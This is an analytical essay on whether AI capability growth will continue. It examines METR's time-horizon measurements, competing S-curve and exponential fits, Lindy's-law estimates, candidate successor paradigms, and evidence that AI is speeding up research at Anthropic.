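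The measuring scale can also create an apparent bend in the trend or hide a real one. Even after METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, so measured horizons would flatten near the longest tasks even if ability kept growing. Adding longer tasks solves that problem, but Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen point out that the relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI need not stay the same for longer tasks. Steady progress would look like a slowdown if difficulty rose unusually steeply with length, or like a leap if it barely rose.

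They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, so the conversion doesn't seem to have produced the exponential so far. They don't dispute the exponential. METR estimates time horizons without using release dates, so the exponential comes from the data and not from an assumption about growth.

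### Did AI pass its turning point in June 2025?

METR also considered an S-curve in its original analysis, and placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that this result was fragile in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point of their curve was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

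Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth in AI plausible, and say they wanted to show that a plateau fits the data about as well.

Their result depends heavily on how they measured the fit's errors. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. Predicting 8 minutes for GPT-4, when METR measured 4, then adds only 16 to the total error, while a 10% error on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188. The newest few models therefore largely determine the curve.

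METR's uncertainty about each time horizon is closer to a percentage of the horizon than to a fixed number of minutes, and it is largest for the newest models. A curve fitted to the horizons in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors in minutes. Fitting to the logarithms of the horizons suits such data better.

The fit also implies a low ceiling. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which this fit puts at 6 June 2025, between the releases of o3 and Grok 4. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), gives METR's figures for these models as 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes. If the curve passes close to both, it levels off between 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

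### A model with two ceilings

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which separates the abilities of the base model from the gains due to reasoning:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" and "reasoning" are each S-curves that depend on the release date, and γ₁ and γ₂ (gamma) are constants fitted to the data. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The two parts are multiplied because reasoning makes a good base model much more useful but is useless without one.

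The idea is that new technologies tend to improve fastest soon after they appear. Developers had been training models to reason for little more than a year, so rapid gains from reasoning could have hidden a slowdown in everything else. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and reasoning was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

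Once both curves have passed their inflection points, each part can at most double. The model therefore allows less than a fourfold increase in the time horizon after June 2026, however long developers keep working.

Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves, and with splines, which are flexible curves made of polynomial pieces. They compared all the fits by their mean squared error. The time horizons appear to be in minutes, so the square root gives a typical error in minutes:

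| Model | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves appear to fit better, but the comparison is unfair because only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise this particular error. METR minimised errors in the logarithm, and Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

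The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part model with exponentials becomes a single exponential, so it can match METR's curve almost exactly. If it had been fitted to minimize the same error, its error would have been about as low or lower, but it was more than eight times as large. That gap must come from the fitting method, and the other gaps in the table could too.

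### What the theorem about S-curves proves

To explain how S-curves can look exponential for a long time, Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about products of them. They considered k components with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the standard S-curve, and the spacing α (alpha) is at least 2. Before time 0, the product grows roughly like e^(kx), because all k components are still growing exponentially. Between the inflection points it is roughly

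f(x) ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

After the last inflection point, at time kα, it stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

The proof is sound, but the theorem gives less support for a plateau than it seems to. In the middle formula, the proportional growth rate is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. With three components, the rate drops from 3 to 2 to 1 as they flatten in turn. On a logarithmic chart, the line would become less steep for years before the plateau, whereas METR's line stayed straight from 2019 and then became steeper in 2024. The fitted two-part model can speed up only because its reasoning term switches on with the first reasoning models, and the theorem doesn't allow for a term that switches on partway through.

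The theorem also assumes that the number of components is fixed, so no new ones arrive. Suppose instead that a new component arrives every Δ years and eventually multiplies ability by c. The product then grows by a factor of c every Δ years, with the same doubling time as the sum of S-curves above. Whether growth continues depends entirely on whether new components keep arriving.

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's extrapolation amounts to a prediction that breakthroughs will continue, while their own fitted model shows what happens if none comes. They leave it to specialists to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely. The plateau in their model therefore follows from the assumption that there will be no new breakthrough, which METR's data can't test until existing methods stop producing gains.

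There is also little sign that base ability was close to a ceiling. OpenAI's pretraining error fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before, which fits poorly with a base curve that passed its inflection point in 2024.

### What METR measured next

METR's later figures cast doubt on the single S-curve almost immediately. The dates below come from METR's log. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figure for Opus 4.5, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for the three newer models.

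| Model | METR published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 8 May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was already above the implied ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes, on the same set of tasks. METR published it seven weeks before the paper's date of 9 February 2026, but Ge and colleagues left it out. The estimate was very uncertain, so it would not have refuted their curve on its own.

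METR measured the three newer models on its larger task set, which had raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5.7 hours. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice this adjusted ceiling, though the low end of its range, 5 hours, was below it. Mythos Preview's estimate was nearly three times the adjusted ceiling, but METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable. Even with these caveats, the two results make a ceiling under 6 hours very hard to defend.

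The early 2026 results don't show whether the two-part model or METR's original exponential is better, because the two gave similar forecasts until July. Both forecasts were too low. Lee gives GPT-5 a horizon of 3 hours, and doubling that every seven months from August 2025 leads to about 5.4 hours by February 2026. Doubling it every 89 days, the rate METR had estimated in January for the period since 2024, leads to about 12 hours, which is what METR then measured for Opus 4.6. METR's range is wide, so the match is partly luck, but the faster exponential gave the best forecast.

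The second half of 2026 was a better test of the two-part model because the plateau it projected should have begun to show by then. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November, after METR had added much longer tasks. The plateau has not appeared, though a few months is a short test.

Forecasts of faster growth have failed as well. A reader in tdo's thread noted that a curve from AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, showed a time horizon of about four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 at that success rate was 27 minutes.

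That figure also shows how easily a single measure can suggest a plateau. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was already 25 minutes in August, so four months of progress added only 2 minutes. Over the same months, the horizon at 50% success more than doubled. METR says the two trends are very similar over longer periods.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warns against reading too much into the 50% chart. He argues that succeeding half the time is a low bar, that the chart covers only software tasks, and that it doesn't show how developers achieved the gains. He suspects that much of the recent progress came from adding tools such as code interpreters to the models, and less from making them larger. These are good reasons to doubt that the trend must continue, but they don't show when it will end. If Marcus is right about the tools, developers found another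 source of progress in time to keep the trend going.

Ge and colleagues want forecasters to judge competing curves by how well they predict later results. This is the right test, and Epoch AI applied a version of it to its own measures of AI ability. But the test takes time, and Sarma and colleagues note that too few predictions about AI have been settled so far to show which forecasting methods are reliable.

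### Scott Alexander's reply

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander answered Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, and he cites the airspeed record as a trend that successive technologies sustained for decades until no new ones followed. But he objects to using this truism to suggest that a trend is about to flatten, and he lists cases in which experts made that mistake.

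United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. The International Energy Agency kept predicting in its yearly World Energy Outlook that the growth of solar power would stall, but it didn't. Alexander ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first, and reproduces a chart in which the next model released after their analysis lies far above their curve.

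METR's log supports his main point, but his account simplifies what happened. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had both exceeded the curve's ceiling before the paper came out, so the model he marks wasn't the first to contradict the curve, which makes the curve look worse. But he presents the curve as the team's prediction of the likely future, when they had offered it as a plausible alternative. He also leaves out how uncertain METR's newest figures were.

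His list can't show how often such warnings are wrong, because he chose only warnings that turned out to be wrong. It would be easy to make a similar list of people who extrapolated for too long, including Henry Adams, who expected coal's doubling to carry over to human thought. The examples show that people can know that a trend must flatten without knowing when.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when an exponential will flatten is to understand what produces it. In an epidemic, forecasters can estimate the ceiling early, because the disease can't infect more people than are susceptible. They can combine that with how fast it spreads and how soon patients recover. For AI, forecasters know a good deal about the cost of data centres but much less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, and nobody really knows why scaling laws work or whether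 they will stop working. For someone who doesn't trust any model of these causes, Alexander recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law.

### How Lindy's law gives 22%

Lindy's law predicts that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander gives the example of a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour seems likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, arriving in the hour before the next eruption would be an extraordinary coincidence.

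The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a trend has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life, then the fraction already over, a/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least a + s, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + s). The probability of that is simply a/(a + s), so

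chance of ending within s years = 1 − a/(a + s)

Alexander counts from 2019, the year most people say rapid scaling began, so the trend has lasted seven years. The chance that it ends within the next two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven years is 50%.

Alexander says that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but seven is the median. The mean under this formula is infinite, because the small chance of an extremely long life raises it without limit. The formula is one of the Pareto distributions, in which the chance of surviving s more years is a/(a + s) raised to some power. The mean is seven more years only if the power is 2, which raises the chance of ending within two years to 40% and lowers the median to 2.9 years. Alexander wonders what a Pareto distribution means for AI, and the record of AI doesn't show which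 power is right.

The starting date matters even more. As Alexander describes it, the rule predicts when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. By METR's figures, the time horizon's growth rate changed in 2024, two years before he wrote. Counting from 2024, the rule gives a 1 − 2/4, or 50%, chance of another change within the next two years.

| Start of the count | Years so far, in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
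|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 13% |
| Start of rapid scaling, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1 | 67% |

Even the most recent change is hard to date from public information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled after October 2025. He notes that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that the only change was a single jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased Anthropic models.

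Lindy's law doesn't distinguish between speeding up and slowing down, and both recent changes were accelerations. The 50% is therefore the chance of a change of pace in either direction. The chance of a slowdown would be lower, but we can't use the rule to estimate how much lower.

The choice of starting date makes less difference to whether the trend lasts long enough for AI to reach a particular level. METR predicted in its original paper that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above the 16 hours that Mythos Preview reached in May 2026. If the trend is counted from 2019, with an average doubling time of 197 days, reaching 167 hours takes about 22 months, and the chance that the trend ends first is 21%. If it is counted from 2024, with a doubling time of 89 days, that takes 10 months, and the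 chance is 29%. A more recent start makes the trend look less secure, but it also shortens the time needed to reach the target. This supports Alexander's point that a plateau prevents AI from reaching a given level only if it comes early enough.

### When Lindy's law is a poor guide

The derivation assumes that people look at a trend at a random moment in its life. But trends attract attention after they have already gone far. Most people hear about a fad near its peak, so if they applied the rule that day, they would usually expect the fad to last too long. Interest in METR's chart likewise grew after years of rapid progress. This makes the present a less random moment than the rule requires, though it doesn't mean that AI is near its peak.

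The rule also applies only to things that don't wear out or run up against a known limit. We know how long people live, so we don't expect a 90-year-old to live another 90 years. Part of AI's growth is similarly limited by the money available for chips. Counting from 2019, Lindy's law gives a 58% chance that the trend will last at least five more years. But if spending on AI kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would exceed a third of current US economic output within that time. Spending growth will therefore probably slow sooner than the rule suggests, and whether the trend continues would then depend on whether algorithms or automated research could make up the difference.

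Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some alarming level should either offer a causal model or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law as the default. He is right that "every exponential ends" is not an answer by itself. But the exact figure of 22% is not reliable, because reasonable choices of the starting date and the power give anything from 13% to 67%. The estimate is best used to check confident claims that the trend will end this year or last another decade.

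The rule doesn't help predict whether a new method will replace the current one, because its only input is how long the trend has lasted. It gives the same estimate whether one method or several in succession produced the seven years of growth, and whether or not researchers have a promising candidate for the next one.

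## Would a successor be ready if current AI methods stalled?

The argument's fourth premise is that when an AI method stalls, a successor will arrive soon enough and resume from the level already reached. AI progress had not stalled by late 2026, so nobody can test this premise directly. Researchers are working on several alternatives to today's language models, and companies have enough computing power to try them. But none has matched the best language models across the range of work those models do, and the methods least like today's would probably take longest to catch up.

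### The case for a short delay

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander disputes that human-level AI must be a long way off if it needs a new paradigm. Some people argue this because they think language models can never reach human-level ability. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that AI needs a new paradigm, and asks how new it would have to be.

He pictures AI methods as a family tree. Today's chatbots all descend from the Transformer, which came from deep learning, which came from the first neural networks. He argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks too, because the brain is one. So the sceptics' disagreement with everyone else is mostly about which branch will lead to it. On his reading, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks human-level AI could come from deep learning but not from language models,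 while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

Alexander expects that if language models stalled, companies would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already have. ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, but he attributes most of that time to building up to large training runs, which companies wouldn't have to do again because they would already own the computers. He expects the new method to start about where language models stopped and to improve at about the same rate, because he thinks new paradigms matter mainly when an old one can no longer turn more computing into better results.

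The Transformer fits this description. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older LSTM grew with the size of the training run, so developers who had stayed with the LSTM would have got less and less for their money.

But part of the essay gives reason to doubt that the delay would be short. Alexander writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while language models keep improving. If so, nobody will have tested the alternatives at full scale when they are needed. A few months may be enough for one large training run, but it's not long to find and fix everything that goes wrong with an unfamiliar method. In the five years before ChatGPT, developers had to work out how to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant as well as scale it up, and Alexander's list of landmarks includes the use of human feedback for this in 2022.

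### Where the 25% comes from

Alexander estimates a 25% chance of an advance as large as the Transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as large as deep learning within five. Both figures come from Lindy's law, which gives a 25% chance that a wait will end within a third of the time it has already lasted. In 2026, the Transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, was 16.

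The same rule gives very different answers for other landmarks on his list:

| The next advance must be as large as | Years before 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Training on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| The Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
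| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The estimate therefore depends mainly on how large an advance AI needs, which the rule can't determine, and also on what Alexander left off his list. The list omits the standard way to train networks with several layers, which became widely known in 1986. If AI needs a change that basic, the 25% point is 13 years away.

Lindy's law uses only the time since the latest landmark, not the gaps between earlier ones. After Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated a simple neural network in 1958, the list has three more landmarks up to and including the Transformer, so advances of at least that size came about once every 20 years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of another within three years is 1 − e^(−3/20), or 14%. If the average gap is instead seven years, the time from deep learning to the Transformer, the chance is 35%.

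Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than Lindy's law predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves. He accepts that the easiest discoveries may come first, but expects the extra researchers to make up for it. That is roughly what happened in chipmaking, although the industry needed 18 times as many researchers.

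Even an accurate estimate of this kind wouldn't show whether a successor would be ready. The next advance as large as the Transformer might make language models cheaper, or greatly improve robotics, without removing whatever caused the stall.

### What researchers are building instead

The news site Transformer surveys alternatives to scaling in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. It finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The researchers who doubt scaling mostly believe that human minds have some basic ability that language models lack, but they disagree about what that is.

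LeCun thinks a successor would need to understand how the world behaves. Before he left Meta he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which learn to predict what will happen next, including what would follow from an action. An AI system with a good world model could predict the results of several plans before choosing one.

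LeCun's design is called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A language model predicts the next word, and a comparable video model would predict every pixel. JEPA instead compresses its input into a more abstract summary and then makes predictions about that summary. For a video of a car passing a tree, the summary might keep the car's position and speed but omit the movement of each leaf, so the system would not waste computation on unpredictable details.

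Meta's V-JEPA 2 gives some evidence that this approach works. A robot using it learned to move particular objects on command, though it had never seen those objects before. Language models handle this kind of task badly. But moving objects is very far from writing software or proving theorems, so a system built this way could not simply continue from where language models stopped.

Other researchers want systems to learn mainly by reinforcement learning. Language-model developers already use it, but only after training the model on an enormous amount of human writing. In the purer version, a system learns from its own trial and error, not from material people have selected. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described one such algorithm, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. It predicts how well things will turn out and corrects each prediction using the next one, so the system can learn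 before the final result arrives. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system works in much the same way.

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. A writer for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to get a licence, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation, and they still make strange mistakes. The comparison overstates people's advantage, because they have spent years learning how objects move before they first drive. A world model is meant to supply that earlier learning. A system with a good one could do much of its trial and error in its own simulations, but so far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

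Continual learning addresses a narrower weakness. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can learn from a document during a session but doesn't retain what it learned. A system that kept updating itself could learn a job as a new employee does, but training a network on new material can damage its existing abilities. Amodei doubts that this weakness matters much, because models can learn a great deal within one long session. If he is wrong, continual learning could build on existing language models, so it is one of the candidates most likely to start at their level of ability.

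Neurosymbolic systems, which Marcus favours, combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols like those in the expert systems of the 1980s. A rule for adding two numbers always gives the right answer, while a network that has learned addition from examples may make mistakes. Marcus credits code interpreters with much of AI's recent progress. These interpreters follow explicit rules, so a language model that writes and runs programs is already a simple neurosymbolic system. If Marcus is right, part of the successor he wants already exists as an addition to language models.

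Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on AlexNet, puts less weight on any one method. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says AI is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This supports Alexander's point that the computers already exist, but it also implies that progress is now limited by good ideas, which companies can't order from a supplier.

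At least one leading company, Google DeepMind, is already looking beyond language models. At the start of 2025 it announced plans to build large models that simulate the world, and other companies already use such world models to generate realistic images and train driverless cars. Alexander therefore seems to have been too pessimistic about companies' willingness to explore, which makes his conclusion more plausible. An alternative that already earns money could improve for years before anyone needed it to replace language models, just as transistors improved while they were used in radios.

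### Would today's computers suit a new method?

Alexander's argument about existing computers assumes that a new method could use them well. In training, a Transformer can process all the words of a passage together, which suits chips that do many calculations at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. A method made of many small steps, each needing the result of the one before, would leave most of the chip idle.

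Suppose a new method got only a tenth as much useful work out of each chip. The computing capacity added each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take two and a half years to make up the difference. Engineers have also spent years tuning software to run today's models efficiently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a 2.5-fold reduction in the cost of matching GPT-2 to such tuning, and a very different method would start without that benefit.

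The chips could also lead researchers to overlook a good idea long before any stall. Researchers test new methods on the machines they have, so a method that runs slowly on them may look worse than it is and lose funding. Neural networks themselves went decades without suitable hardware. Economists call this kind of outcome lock-in, and Lu and colleagues cite research on how fields close off alternatives this way.

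Current AI chips would suit some successors better than others. JEPA, reinforcement learning and continual learning all use neural networks, so they need much the same arithmetic as language models. Methods that abandon neural networks would be at the greatest disadvantage, and AI would need one of them if neural networks themselves had reached their limit. Robots are also limited by the time it takes to practise in the real world, which better chips can't shorten.

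### Is the field using up its alternatives?

Alexander's proposals depend on a supply of research ideas. Lu and colleagues counted nouns in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers and found that researchers' attention had narrowed since 2017, and that the number of ideas in active use fell more steeply after the Transformer than after AlexNet.

Two other findings by Lu and colleagues point the same way. Citations became more unevenly spread across papers. On a scale where 0 means that every paper gets the same number, the figure rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. Reviewers also became less sure of their own judgement. In 73,089 peer reviews from 2017 to 2025, their average self-rated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. One likely reason is that so many newcomers have entered AI that conferences struggle to find expert reviewers. Less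 confident reviewers may find it harder to recognise the value of an unfamiliar approach.

The claim that each breakthrough exhausts ideas more severely than the last rests on weaker evidence. For each period, Lu and colleagues fitted the number of live ideas with an S-curve that could decline after some year. The curve has six adjustable numbers, and the period from AlexNet to the Transformer contains only about six yearly counts, so the curve would fit almost any pattern well. The period after 2017 has more data, but its latest counts may be too low because they miss some of the newest ideas. The count includes a new idea only if at least ten papers use it in one year and at least ten in the next, and the data come from a snapshot taken in December 2025. Databases also add many papers late.

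Counting new nouns can also miss the most important ideas. "Transformer" and "attention", the name of the Transformer's core mechanism, were both ordinary engineering words long before 2017, so the count could have missed the field's largest recent breakthrough. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases, which makes this less worrying, but neither count distinguishes valuable ideas from fashionable terms. On the other hand, a word can reach ten papers more easily as the number of papers grows, so a fall in live ideas is more striking than it would be in a field of constant size.

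Papers reveal even less about work inside companies, where much of the search for a successor now takes place. Transformer mentions at least one startup that has told nobody what it is building. This secrecy means the published record understates the variety of current research, but it also stops other researchers from building on the unpublished ideas.

Lu and colleagues agree with Alexander more than their title suggests, writing that the seeds of the next breakthrough are almost certainly in the field already. But Alexander expects companies to recognise the right one within months, while Lu and colleagues report that neither citation patterns nor peer reviews reliably show which line of research will start the next cycle. If Lu and colleagues are right, companies would have to try many candidates, and the delay would depend on how quickly and cheaply they could test them.

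### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI systems could make that search faster. The most detailed outside evidence of how much they already help is METR's November 2026 finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR's staff worked at the company from August to October, interviewed researchers and examined results for unreleased models. They wrote that it would not surprise them if the true speedup were closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8.

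The estimate depends a good deal on the analysis. METR's central figure from benchmark scores was 1.9, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

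In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have sped up because it got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI assistance explained the second speedup, nostalgebraist argues, it would be odd that each company had sped up just once and by about the same amount.

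This matters for the fourth premise because, if nostalgebraist is right that the speedup came from a new training method, AI may have contributed little to research. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits that account fairly well, and METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. But METR's attribution to AI refers to the acceleration as of October 2026 and rests partly on evidence Anthropic has kept private. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the speedup each explanation accounts for.

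Anthropic broadly accepts METR's findings. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it's hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, arguing that details of what was driving the speedup could help others go faster.

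Five days later, on 10 November, the company told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before had said that the model probably did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

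### Why faster coding doesn't speed up everything

Researchers themselves perceive a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

In July, METR (2026) examined one reason for the difference. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. On one of METR's interpretations, AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast, but extra code was of limited use without more of everything else, so researchers moved their time to other work. On another, coding had sped up less and each extra piece of code was worth more.

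Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Making the coding 23 times as fast would then make the whole project only 1.9 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed, because the other work would take as long as before.

Computing power is another constraint, since researchers with faster assistants still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that making staff four times as fast at everything would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. If the same relationship held at higher speeds, doubling the pace of progress would require staff to be about 5.6 times as fast. When the post appeared, Redwood thought it very unlikely that AI was making staff even four times as productive.

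### Would faster research find a new paradigm sooner?

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that are easy to check. METR warns that its index may therefore overstate real improvement, according to Infobae. Some of the work of looking for a new paradigm is well specified. Once somebody has described a method, AI can write the code, run small trials and compare the results with existing models. But thinking of a promising method is much harder to specify, and so is deciding whether a disappointing result means the idea is bad or the trial was too small.

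AI would therefore help most in the situation Alexander describes, where good proposals exist and companies have to find out which one works. Suppose it would take researchers two years to think of a successor and another two to test and develop it. If AI made only the testing and development four times as fast, the total would fall from four years to two and a half. If the idea already existed, the delay would fall from two years to six months.

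AI could also reinforce the narrowing that worries Lu and colleagues. They cite research finding that AI tools increase individual scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science as a whole. A model trained on the existing literature may be best at suggesting small variations on today's methods. But AI coding tools would make it easier to rebuild a neglected method for modern chips, and a company with thousands of AI agents can have them test ideas on which it wouldn't risk a researcher's career.

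If progress in language models stalled, researchers could still use the existing models to look for a replacement, an aid that earlier generations of AI researchers did not have.

### When can AI research sustain itself?

A larger effect is possible if each improvement in AI speeds up the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that most useful inventions do little to speed up their own improvement. The first successful office photocopier, in 1959, saved time for many researchers, including those designing the next photocopier. But the saving was tiny compared with the work needed to make a better machine, so the feedback died out almost at once.

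They set out the condition for the process to sustain itself: each doubling of research effort has to at least double the performance of the software, and this has to hold over many doublings. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that software which is twice as efficient does twice as much research each month. Write the relationship as

software efficiency = (total research so far)^r

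where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

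When r equals 1, the result is the steady exponential in Kurzweil's simpler model. Research can get harder without r falling below 1. For example, chipmakers needed 18 times as many researchers, or about four doublings, but chip density doubled about 22 times over the same period. Density therefore doubled roughly five times for each doubling of researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several areas of software in which r is usually above 1, and they think an accelerating process is about as likely as not. But in the past, computing power usually grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra computing. If so, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks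 several times during the assessment and isn't confident in that conclusion.

The process would also have to stop somewhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computing as a person to learn, which would leave much room for improvement. They assumed that training a model to match a person would take about 10^29 calculations, and that a brain performs about 10^24 by adulthood. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. If one of those were as capable as a person, the gap would be less than a hundredfold. The brain would still show that a system can learn from far less text than language models do, so at least one better method is physically possible.

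Existing estimates of r mostly cover improvements to methods that were already working. If language models stalled, r for those methods would by definition be very low, and more effort on them would achieve little. Whether AI could end the stall would depend on how quickly extra research finds new methods, which nobody has measured.
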